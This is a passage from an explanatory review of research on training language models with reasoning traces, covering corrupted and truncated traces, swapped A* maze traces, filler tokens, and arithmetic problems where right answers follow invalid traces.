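Chandra and colleagues trained a much weaker student, Gemma-2-2B, on a mix of the 27B model's good solutions and its solutions full of invented formulas. As the share with invented formulas rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the student's best score on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%.

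The Berkeley paper was originally subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), drops that subtitle, and its abstract makes a milder claim, that training on examples with wrong content still brings significant gains. The results support the milder claim, at least for a student model this capable.

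### Errors carried through to the answer

A random digit inserted into a trace differs from most real mistakes because the next line may continue as if the mistake had not been made. When a model makes a real mistake, it usually uses the wrong result in later steps. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied such mistakes in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* by training 361 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion weights.

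They first collected 601 wrong answers from a model partway through RL and sorted the mistakes into six types: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operation, a number used in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. A program then inserted one such mistake into a correct solution to a GSM8K word problem and recalculated everything after it. In Dana's trace, if 42 became 46, the next lines would read 4b = 8 and b = 2.

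The researchers varied four things:

- the type of mistake (six)
- its position, in the first or the last equation
- whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong
- the share of damaged examples, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten

That makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 damaged training sets, plus one clean set. The scores below are pass@2.

After SFT on the clean set, the student scored 43.6%. Its average score fell steadily as the share of damaged examples grew, reaching 13.8% when every example was damaged. Mistakes in the first equation did more harm than mistakes in the last, presumably because early mistakes spoil more of what follows. Invented numbers did the least harm of the six types of damage.

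The worst combination was a correct trace followed by a wrong answer. The test scores only the final answer, so a student that learned such examples perfectly would work out the right number, write a different one, and be marked wrong. With the worst training set, the score was almost zero. Some of the fall to 13.8% therefore comes from a habit of misreporting results and is weak evidence about the student's reasoning. The damage was smallest when the trace was wrong but the answer was right.

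Even so, this student was much less tolerant of errors than the Berkeley student. It was about a thirtieth the size and had not been trained to follow instructions. The solutions were also only a few lines long, so a single mistake could spoil most of a solution.

### What later RL repaired

Misra and colleagues then trained each of the 361 students using RL with checked answers on undamaged problems. Nearly all the differences between the students disappeared. The student trained on clean solutions reached 60.7%, and the worst of the others finished 1.8 points lower. Across the students, accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after RL (about −0.06).

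RL without SFT reached only 35.0%, so SFT had contributed something. To find out what, the researchers made tiny training sets of three-line examples that add two random numbers. Half of these sets had wrong sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26". After SFT on eight examples with wrong sums, RL brought the student to 69.3%, well above the result with thousands of clean solutions.

Eight false sums can teach a model the layout of a trace, with markers around the thinking and a particular sign before the answer, but not how to solve word problems. The grading program accepted answers only in that form, and RL without SFT had produced badly formatted traces. Much of the advantage of doing SFT first may therefore be that correct attempts earned rewards from the start of RL. The gap also narrowed when the models had more attempts at each problem. With 32 attempts, RL alone reached 80.1%, and no other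 starting point beat it by ten points or more.

Misra and colleagues suggest that the full solutions did worse than the tiny sets because long training on one style leaves RL less room to explore. That is plausible, but some of the gap may be due to chance. Training on eight correct sums led to 60.9% and training on eight wrong ones led to 69.3%, though there is no obvious reason why false arithmetic would prepare a model better. A gap this large between such similar starting sets suggests that single RL runs vary a lot.

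The repair also depended on problems with known answers. It shows that bad SFT data did not destroy the student's ability to learn the task, so a developer who plans to run RL afterwards may not need to filter traces very carefully. A student that gets only SFT, as DeepSeek's six did, has no later training stage to correct the errors.

### Missing steps

Long traces often repeat and digress, so some of their text should be unnecessary for training. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested which parts can be removed. They treated each paragraph of a trace as a step and kept 200 steps from the beginning, the end, or both ends. One of the models they trained was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was also used in the Berkeley experiment. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 after training on 1,000 traces.

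| Training data | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| Beginning and end | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Beginning only | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| End only | 71.8 | 57.0 |
| Random steps | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| Traces condensed by Claude | 60.1 | – |

Cutting the middle of the traces did no harm, including for two students trained on 100,000 traces from another dataset. It is less certain that cutting helped, because most of the 32B student's improvement comes from AIME, where its score rose from 64.4% to 68.9%. These scores are probably averages of three runs, in which case the student got four more answers right out of 90.

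Keeping randomly chosen steps preserved as much text as removing the middle of the trace, but the results were clearly worse, especially for the smaller student. This is likely because removing the middle breaks the trace in one place, while choosing steps at random breaks it in many, much as deleting or shuffling steps did in the Berkeley experiments. Traces condensed by Claude gave the worst results, perhaps because they summarized the search instead of showing it.

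Hwang and colleagues explain their result by how models use a trace when writing the answer. The model's attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, was concentrated on the beginning and end of the trace. Replacing the middle with the model's own text also made the model slightly more confident of the original answer (a perplexity of 1.52, against 1.54 with the full trace). But both findings concern what a model needs to write the answer, which is a tiny part of the training text. A middle that doesn't help with the answer could still teach a student how to search, so the training results are better evidence that a student can do without it.

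The effect of a gap also seems to depend on what comes after it. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes students that learned to operate websites from a teacher's thoughts and actions. A student trained on whole thoughts, which averaged about 1,000 characters, completed 41.5% of its tasks, and one trained without thoughts completed 33.6%. Training on thoughts cut off partway gave worse results than training without thoughts, with 31.0% completed when the cut came after 500 characters and 26.8% when it came after 250. In *Distilling the Essence*, however, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained students on only the first half of each example and kept about 91% of the score from whole examples.

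The two results are compatible if students learn to copy the way a trace breaks off. In the website data, an action follows the broken thought, so the student practises stopping mid-sentence and acting. In the other experiment, the text ends at the break, so the student never sees an answer follow half a trace. That experiment also trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, which gives them more information than plain SFT does.

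Removing the trace entirely usually lowers accuracy too. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), the best student trained on answers alone scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% for training on full traces.

Short solutions contain much less repetition than long traces. A long trace may state a result three times and check it twice, so a student can lose one statement and still find another, but each line of a six-line solution may be the only place where a result appears. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that removing steps from short worked solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.83%. Using a model trained to find and fill such gaps in a public dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six tests from 43.9% to 49.7%.

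### Why random errors do so little harm

The SFT loss explains why a student can learn from traces in which most digits are wrong. Suppose that at some point in a calculation digit i appears in a share qᵢ of the training examples, and the student gives it probability pᵢ. The average loss there is

− Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

which is smallest when pᵢ = qᵢ for every digit. Training therefore pushes the student's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If a program replaces a share c of all digits with random ones, a tenth of the replacements happen to be right. The right digit then appears with frequency 1 − 0.9c and each wrong digit with frequency 0.1c.

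| Digits randomised | Frequency of the right digit | Frequency of each wrong digit | Berkeley student's average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 66.3 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 64.5 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 64.2 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 62.0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

With 70% of the digits randomised, the right digit is still five times as common as any other, so a student that picks the most probable digit will pick the right one. Once all the digits are randomised, the right digit is no more common than the others, and the student learns to write digits at random. The scores follow this pattern, falling gradually at first and then sharply.

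The argument depends on the student being able to work out the right digit from the surrounding text, which is easier if it can already do arithmetic. For simple tasks, it can learn this from the damaged traces themselves. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a model with only 410 million weights on program-written traces of long addition. It learned to add perfectly with 70% of the digits in every trace corrupted, but learned nothing with 90% corrupted. If a corrupted digit always changes to a different one, 90% is the point at which the right digit is no more common than each wrong one.

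Traces helped here because the model could draw on several earlier lines, so one bad line did not determine the next. When Havrilla and Iyer trained the model on answers alone, accuracy fell in proportion to the share of bad examples. Errors that carried into later lines did more harm than isolated ones, even at lower rates, because the later lines were consistent with the error and gave the model less evidence that it was wrong.

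The same reasoning may explain why invented numbers did the least harm in the study of 361 models. The program drew them at random from 1 to 1,000, so no particular wrong number became common. By contrast, multiplying where the solution should divide is the same mistake each time, so a student model can learn it as a rule.

A pretrained student can thus tolerate many errors if they are scattered, differ from one example to the next and concern things it learned in pretraining or can infer from the rest of the trace. It can also tolerate a missing passage if the remaining text is still coherent. But when every trace has the same fault, such as starting in the middle of an argument, stopping before an action or giving a number without deriving it, SFT teaches that fault like any other predictable pattern.

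## Mazes: training on traces from the wrong problem

The damaged traces in the previous section were in ordinary language, so nobody could say exactly how much of each one was valid. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead used mazes, where a program can check every step of a trace. Some models they trained on traces from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the right traces, or better. The work comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also ran the reader study described earlier. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2026.

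### A* search and its traces

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of cells, each either free or a wall. The answer is a plan, which is a list of moves up, down, left or right. A plan is correct if it passes only through free cells and ends at the goal, even if a shorter route exists.

The traces come from A*, a search algorithm from 1968. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives every cell n on the open list a score

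f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* takes the cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It repeats this until it closes the goal, and then follows its steps back to get the path.

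A modified version of A* prints a line whenever it creates or closes a cell. The line gives the cell's coordinates, then g and h, each marked with a "c" for cost. In the invented example below, the start is (0, 0), the goal is (2, 1), and there is a wall at (1, 0).

| Trace line | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c3 | Puts the start on the open list |
| close 0 0 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
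| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Finds the cell above; the cell to the right is a wall |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores it |
| create 0 2 c2 c3 | Finds a cell with a score of 5 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Finds a cell with a score of 3 |
| close 1 1 c2 c1 | Explores the cell with the lower score |
| create 1 2 c3 c2 | Finds another cell with a score of 5 |
| create 2 1 c3 c0 | Finds the goal |
| close 2 1 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal in three moves |

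The checker reads a model's trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or that leads to a different path from the one in the model's plan. If the fourth line above were "close 1 1 c2 c1", the whole trace would be invalid, because no earlier line created that cell.

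The test is strict, because a single mistake in thousands of tokens is enough to fail. However, the paper lists no error for closing a cell when another has a lower score, so a valid trace is a legal search, though perhaps not the exact one A* would have made.

### Right traces, swapped traces and no traces

The researchers used the design of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which left about 380 million weights. They set these weights at random instead of starting from a pretrained model, so this is not strictly fine-tuning. But the models still learned by predicting the next token of traces from a teacher, the A* algorithm, and they could not have learned anything about mazes beforehand.

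Each training set had 500,000 mazes. One version gave only the correct plans, and another put the A* trace before each plan. The third kept each maze's correct plan but paired it with a swapped trace, meaning a trace from a different maze with a different start, goal and walls.

The mazes came in two main types. The first, made with Wilson's algorithm, has no loops, so there is only one route between any two cells. The second has walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, which leaves loops and open areas. The tests added three types that no model had trained on: two more without loops (Kruskal and DFS) and one that resembles caves. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved, out of 1,000 of each type.

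| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, right trace | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped trace | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, right trace | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped trace | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

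The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. They wrote what looked like a search of a different maze, usually starting from the wrong cell, and then gave a correct plan.

On Wilson mazes, the difference between right and swapped traces is only 34 mazes out of 1,000, with one training run each, so it is best treated as a tie. The 33-point gap on random-wall mazes is much better supported. With different starting weights, the scores were 64.9% for right traces and 86.8% for swapped ones, and a different random reassignment of the traces gave 86.4%. But the paper doesn't report a model trained on random-wall mazes without traces, so it is unclear how much either kind of trace helped there.

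When the right-trace model solved a Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the random-wall mazes it solved. On the familiar Wilson mazes, then, a correct answer nearly always came with a valid trace, though it doesn't guarantee one, as Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise.

The link between correct answers and valid traces was weaker on harder mazes. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes for which A* needed 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct answers had valid traces. When A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved 16.2% of mazes, and 51.8% of its correct answers had valid traces. A program that runs A* still works when a search gets slightly longer, so the model had not fully learned the algorithm.

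The model trained on Wilson mazes also failed on some very easy problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion paper, reports a test on 100 grids with no maze between the start and the goal. The model solved five, and it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. So a long trace may mean only that a problem is unlike the training data.

### Mixtures of right and swapped traces

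In a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, replacing a small share of the traces with traces from the wrong maze reduced accuracy. Accuracy recovered as the share approached 100% and ended up at least as high as with the correct traces.

| Share of traces swapped | Wilson mazes solved (%) | Valid traces among correct answers (%) | Solved after RL (%) | Valid after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 |
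| 50% | 61.8 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 73.6 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 30.3 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

The researchers infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. But the dip may also occur because the two kinds of trace teach different methods. A model trained on right traces can learn to read the path off the trace, while one trained on swapped traces has to ignore the trace and find the path from the maze itself. In a mixed set, neither method always works, and the model gets fewer examples of each. Training on 50,000 right traces together with 50,000 swapped ones would help show whether the dip comes from inconsistent traces or from too few examples of each kind.

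### What RL did to the traces

Many reasoning models in use have been trained using RL with checked answers, so Valmeekam and colleagues applied the same method to theirs, using 10,000 new mazes. The next table follows the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show how many of the 1,000 test mazes the model solved with and without a valid trace.

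| RL steps | Solved (%) | Valid traces among correct answers (%) | Solved, valid trace | Solved, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2 | 81.1 | 456 | 106 |
| 70 | 82.4 | 65.3 | 538 | 286 |
| 140 | 89.1 | 43.4 | 387 | 504 |

At first, RL increased the number of correct answers both with valid traces and with invalid ones. In the second half of training, the number with valid traces fell below its starting level, so all of the final gain came from correct answers with invalid traces.

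RL does not always have this effect. The right-trace model trained on Wilson mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its traces remained valid, even though RL did not reward valid traces. The models trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on random-wall mazes without producing a single valid trace.

### Extra tokens as room for computation

Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, although they contained no information about the route. One explanation is that the extra tokens help the model regardless of their content. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Without a trace, it has to start writing its plan as soon as it has read the maze. A trace gives it thousands of additional positions at which its layers can process the maze, and later tokens can use the results.

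Researchers had already looked for this effect by replacing traces with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. In 2023 tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with dots than when they answered immediately. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model could learn to use them. In its task, called 3SUM, the model had to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

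With 12 entries in the list, a model with 34 million weights scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately, and 100% with dots before the answer. A list of 12 entries has 66 pairs. No pair's sum depends on another's, so the model can use separate dots to add up separate pairs, then look for a third entry that completes one of them.

The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples showed the sums of the pairs instead. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than when it answered immediately. Written examples in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach it to use the dots either.

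When a model writes down a number, that number goes back in at the first layer, and a new round of computation can build on it. A dot adds no new information, so filler tokens help with work that can happen in parallel but can't replace a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

Some recent large models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or a counting sequence between a question and its answer. On short chains of equations, this filler raised the accuracy of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The researchers could read intermediate values from the network's internal states at the filler tokens. Copying those states from one question into another made the first question's answer much more likely, so the model was using what it had computed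 there.

These results show that extra tokens can help whatever their content, but nobody tested this directly on the mazes, for example by training a model on dots in place of the traces. Another kind of network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, provides indirect support. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that such networks, with 6.8 million weights, solved about 94% of a different set of 30 by 30 mazes without writing out a search. However, repeating layers allows a long chain of dependent steps, which filler does not.

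The explanation also predicts that swapped traces will fail when a problem needs a longer chain of steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in school arithmetic.

Swapped traces may also have taught the models facts that hold in every maze, since each trace shows which cells are neighbours and how distances change with each move. A model trained only on plans gets far less practice with these facts. Replacing the traces with dots would keep the extra positions but remove this information, so the same control would test this explanation too.

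### Errors that spoil the answer

Extra computation could explain why swapped traces beat no traces. But correct traces allow just as much extra computation, so something else must explain why they did so much worse than swapped traces on random-wall mazes.

Perhaps correct traces are hard to reproduce, and mistakes in them spoil the answer. A model trained on correct traces learns to rely on the trace for its plan, so if the search goes wrong, the plan probably does too. Training on swapped traces forces the model to get its plan from the maze, so it can write any familiar-looking search without affecting the plan.

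The error counts fit this account. Across all five test types, the right-trace model trained on random-wall mazes wrote malformed traces in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the swapped-trace model. For the models trained on Wilson mazes, the figures were 36% and 10%. But about 7% to 8% of the right-trace models' responses contained a legal search followed by a plan that did not match it, so the plan did not always depend on the trace.

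Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could test it by giving a right-trace model a perfect A* trace and asking only for the plan. If its accuracy rose to nearly 100%, mistakes in its own traces were the problem. Among the explanations considered here, only consistency has an experiment aimed at it. That experiment used mixed traces, and its result can be interpreted in more than one way.

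### A pretrained model on the same mazes

Models trained from scratch on a single task may learn differently from a model pretrained on much of the web. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with about 8 billion weights, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They wrote the traces as English sentences, such as "Adding Node with coordinates (16,15) in the open list". They used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

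| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| No trace | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Right trace | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped trace | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the untrained model. But compared with training on plans alone, training on swapped traces gave no improvement on the loop-free mazes and lowered the score on the caves by 23 points.

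Right traces worked better on DFS mazes, which have long corridors and were not in the training set. The model solved 99.3% of them after training on right traces, compared with 76.6% after training on swapped traces, and every correct answer from the right-trace model came with a valid trace. The result was reversed on random-wall mazes, where swapped traces worked much better, and on caves the model did best without any trace.

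Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have practised mazes in pretraining and needed only to learn the answer format. That would explain why it scored 99.7% without traces, and it would make Wilson mazes useless for comparing kinds of trace. But it would not explain why correct traces did so much better than swapped ones on DFS mazes. This check covers only one model, but it is evidence that the content of a trace can matter for pretrained models.

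### Whether to call the traces thinking

Drawing on their experiments, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that words such as "thinking" lead people to treat a trace as showing how the model reached its answer. They prefer the neutral terms "intermediate tokens" and "derivational traces".

One of their examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek noticed in R1-Zero's traces. They argue that when a model writes "aha", the only change is one more token in the input to its next step, whereas a person says it when something has just changed in their mind. They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort, and the results on grids without mazes support that objection.

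Their practical concern is that traces create false trust. In another study by the group, people saw answers they could not check, and adding a trace or a summary of one made them more likely to believe the answer, whether or not it was right. The group therefore recommends checking the solution itself and ignoring how sensible the trace sounds.

This position is narrower than the title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve accuracy and that some passages may mean what they appear to mean, but they object to assuming that the passages do. Their main question is whether the trace leads logically to the answer, which is a question about validity in the terms used here. They leave aside whether the reasoning is human-like, which they consider too hard to pin down.

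They offer a tentative explanation of their own, that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T)

and training teaches the model to produce such text, which need not make sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The inequality is hard to dispute but also explains little, because it would hold just as well if A were a sound derivation.

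The most direct reply is that swapped traces show only that a model can learn to solve mazes without a meaningful trace. A model trained on correct traces may still use what it writes, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this by altering the correct-trace model's traces to see whether its plans changed.

Some evidence also suggests that written steps can match a model's internal computation. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its working on the equations, each intermediate value appeared in the network's internal states just before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the same values were spread across the filler tokens, much as they would be in a single pass through the network. The equations were simple, so this is weak evidence about long traces full of abandoned attempts.

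A more theoretical reply is that long reasoning has to go through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. A computation longer than a model's limit has to pass through the trace.

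It is harder to say which real problems are long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a related mathematical limit but states that the limit applies only to texts far longer than any real model could read.

The evidence from pretrained models is mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the Berkeley experiment in which a student model learned from traces with mostly random digits. But the same student did worse than before training when the traces included steps from other problems. They also cite their own work on question answering, where Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces gave more right answers than models trained on correct ones. Together with the Qwen3-8B results, these findings suggest that the value of a trace's content depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

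Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical view and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". The magazine's other interviewees accepted that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest models. But their raw traces are private, so outsiders cannot check whether they are any more valid than the maze traces.

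## School arithmetic: checking every step of a trace

The maze models trained on swapped traces solved most of their mazes, so they could find a route without a relevant trace. Arithmetic is a harder test because a long calculation must produce its intermediate values in order. In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment with school word problems and found that training on swapped traces stopped working once the problems got long. Two of them, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, had also worked on the maze experiment.

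### Word problems with a known web of dependencies

The problems come from iGSM, a program that generates unlimited word problems in the style of GSM8K. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built it to find out whether small models trained only on such problems learn to reason or just memorise templates. The program first creates a hierarchy, such as habitats that contain animals that have organs. It then sets which quantities depend on which others and writes one English sentence for each relation. Because iGSM keeps the full list of dependencies, a second program can check every step of any solution.

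Puduppully and colleagues work through this example about a salt marsh, reworded here in plainer English. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in the logic.

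| Quantity | Calculation | Inputs the checker requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee (w) | 18 | None, since the problem gives the number |
| Manatees per marsh (A) | 3 + w = 21 | w |
| Salivary glands per manatee (Q) | A = 21 | A |
| Organs per manatee (m) | Q + w = 39, so 16 | Q and w |
| Organs per marsh (z) | A × m = 336, so 14 | A and m |

No sentence in the problem mentions the last two quantities, so the model has to infer from the hierarchy that a manatee's organs are its ilea and its glands. The information about walruses is not needed to solve the problem.

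The checker rejects a trace if a step uses a letter that no earlier step defined, gets the arithmetic wrong or reads the wrong inputs. It also rejects a trace that does not end with the quantity in the question. The step 21 × 16 = 15 would fail on arithmetic. Using A instead of Q in the fourth step would still give 16, because both are 21, but the checker would reject the step for adding manatees to ilea.

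The checker does not test how a step combines its inputs, so a few wrong solutions pass. In one, the model had to count the bones of all the animals in an enclosure. It used the right six numbers but multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones per lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones per crocodile.

### The claim that small models learn to plan

Ye and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations a solution needs, which is five for the salt marsh problem. They trained models the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on problems with up to 15 operations. The models solved about 99% of new problems of that length and even most problems with 20 to 23 operations. Memorised templates can't explain this, since 15-operation problems alone have at least 7 billion solution patterns and the models have only about 100 million weights.

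The solutions also almost never included a quantity that the question did not need. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that the model plans before it writes. They looked for the plan with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal states. Before the model wrote the first step of the solution, a probe could identify with high accuracy which quantities were needed. The researchers concluded that the model solves these problems much as people do.

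The accuracy figures count a solution as correct only if every step is valid, so they don't measure how often a right answer follows an invalid trace.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues used the same method. They trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no needless steps. They then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

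| Operations | Right answers (%) | Share of right answers with an invalid trace (%) | Invalid traces, all problems (%) | Right answers after a valid trace (%) | Right answers after an invalid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 99.5 | 41 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 96.0 | 32 |
| 21 | 77.8 | 12.5 | 29.1 | 96.0 | 33 |
| 22 | 67.8 | 21.4 | 43.3 | 93.9 | 34 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 57.6 | 93.7 | 32 |

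At 23 operations, nearly a third of the right answers came with an invalid trace. The last two columns suggest that this is because invalid traces became much more common, while the link between trace and answer hardly weakened. From 20 operations to 23, an invalid trace led to the right answer about a third of the time and a valid one at least 93% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues instead describe answers and traces as becoming less closely linked on harder problems. Either way, a right answer is weaker evidence of sound working on an unfamiliar problem than on a familiar one.

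Checking the arithmetic would not catch all the invalid traces either. Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 384 (51%) had the proper form and correct arithmetic, and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Nearly all the rest were garbled, for example by using a letter that no step had defined.

Most of the 384 reached the right answer by luck. In 234 of them, the model used a wrong quantity or result that happened to have the right value, such as A in place of Q. In another 119, it later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such luck is common in iGSM because a quantity has only 23 possible values and any product that includes zero is zero. With larger numbers, a wrong input would seldom lead to the right answer, so the 31.6% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary mathematics.

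The accuracy figures also vary between training runs. Ye and colleagues reported fully valid solutions to 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7% for the new model. A second run of the same recipe gave right answers to 47.3% of these problems, down from 58.0% in the first, and doubling the training made almost no difference. The share of right answers with a valid trace varied less, from 68% to 71% across the three runs.

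Rewarding valid steps may help. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on similar problems with up to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems with 11 to 14. Adding a reward for correct steps to the reward for correct answers raised pass@1 by 4% to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But their test counted an answer only if every step was also right, so the extra reward trained what the test measured. Part of the gain may come from better traces for answers that were already correct.

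### Swapped and shuffled traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained further models on damaged traces. One model was trained on problems paired with traces from other problems. For others, they shuffled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. They also trained a model to answer without a trace. None of the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces wrote a valid trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of operations in the problem.

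| Training traces | All up to 15 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 75.6 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 89.5 | 34.0 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
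| Swapped | 81.7 | 100.0 | 66.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 40.9 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Training on swapped traces gave no benefit here and probably did some harm. The swapped-trace model scored 81.7% (first column), while the model trained without traces scored 87.6% and did at least as well at every length. The swapped-trace score is still high partly because nearly half of the test problems need four operations or fewer, which the model could do without any written working. Matching each problem with a trace from another problem with the same number of operations made no real difference.

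The swapped-trace model had more or less stopped solving problems longer than those in training. It scored about 17% on them, and a program that always answered zero would score about 15%, because many of the products are zero.

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences cost nothing, even at 23 operations. This is less surprising than it sounds. The opening steps often just repeat numbers from the problem, such as the 18 ilea, and the model can look these up again. All the later steps are intact, but a single unreadable passage is enough for the checker to reject the whole trace. (The shuffling covers whole sentences, so the 10% setting scrambles about 21% of the tokens.)

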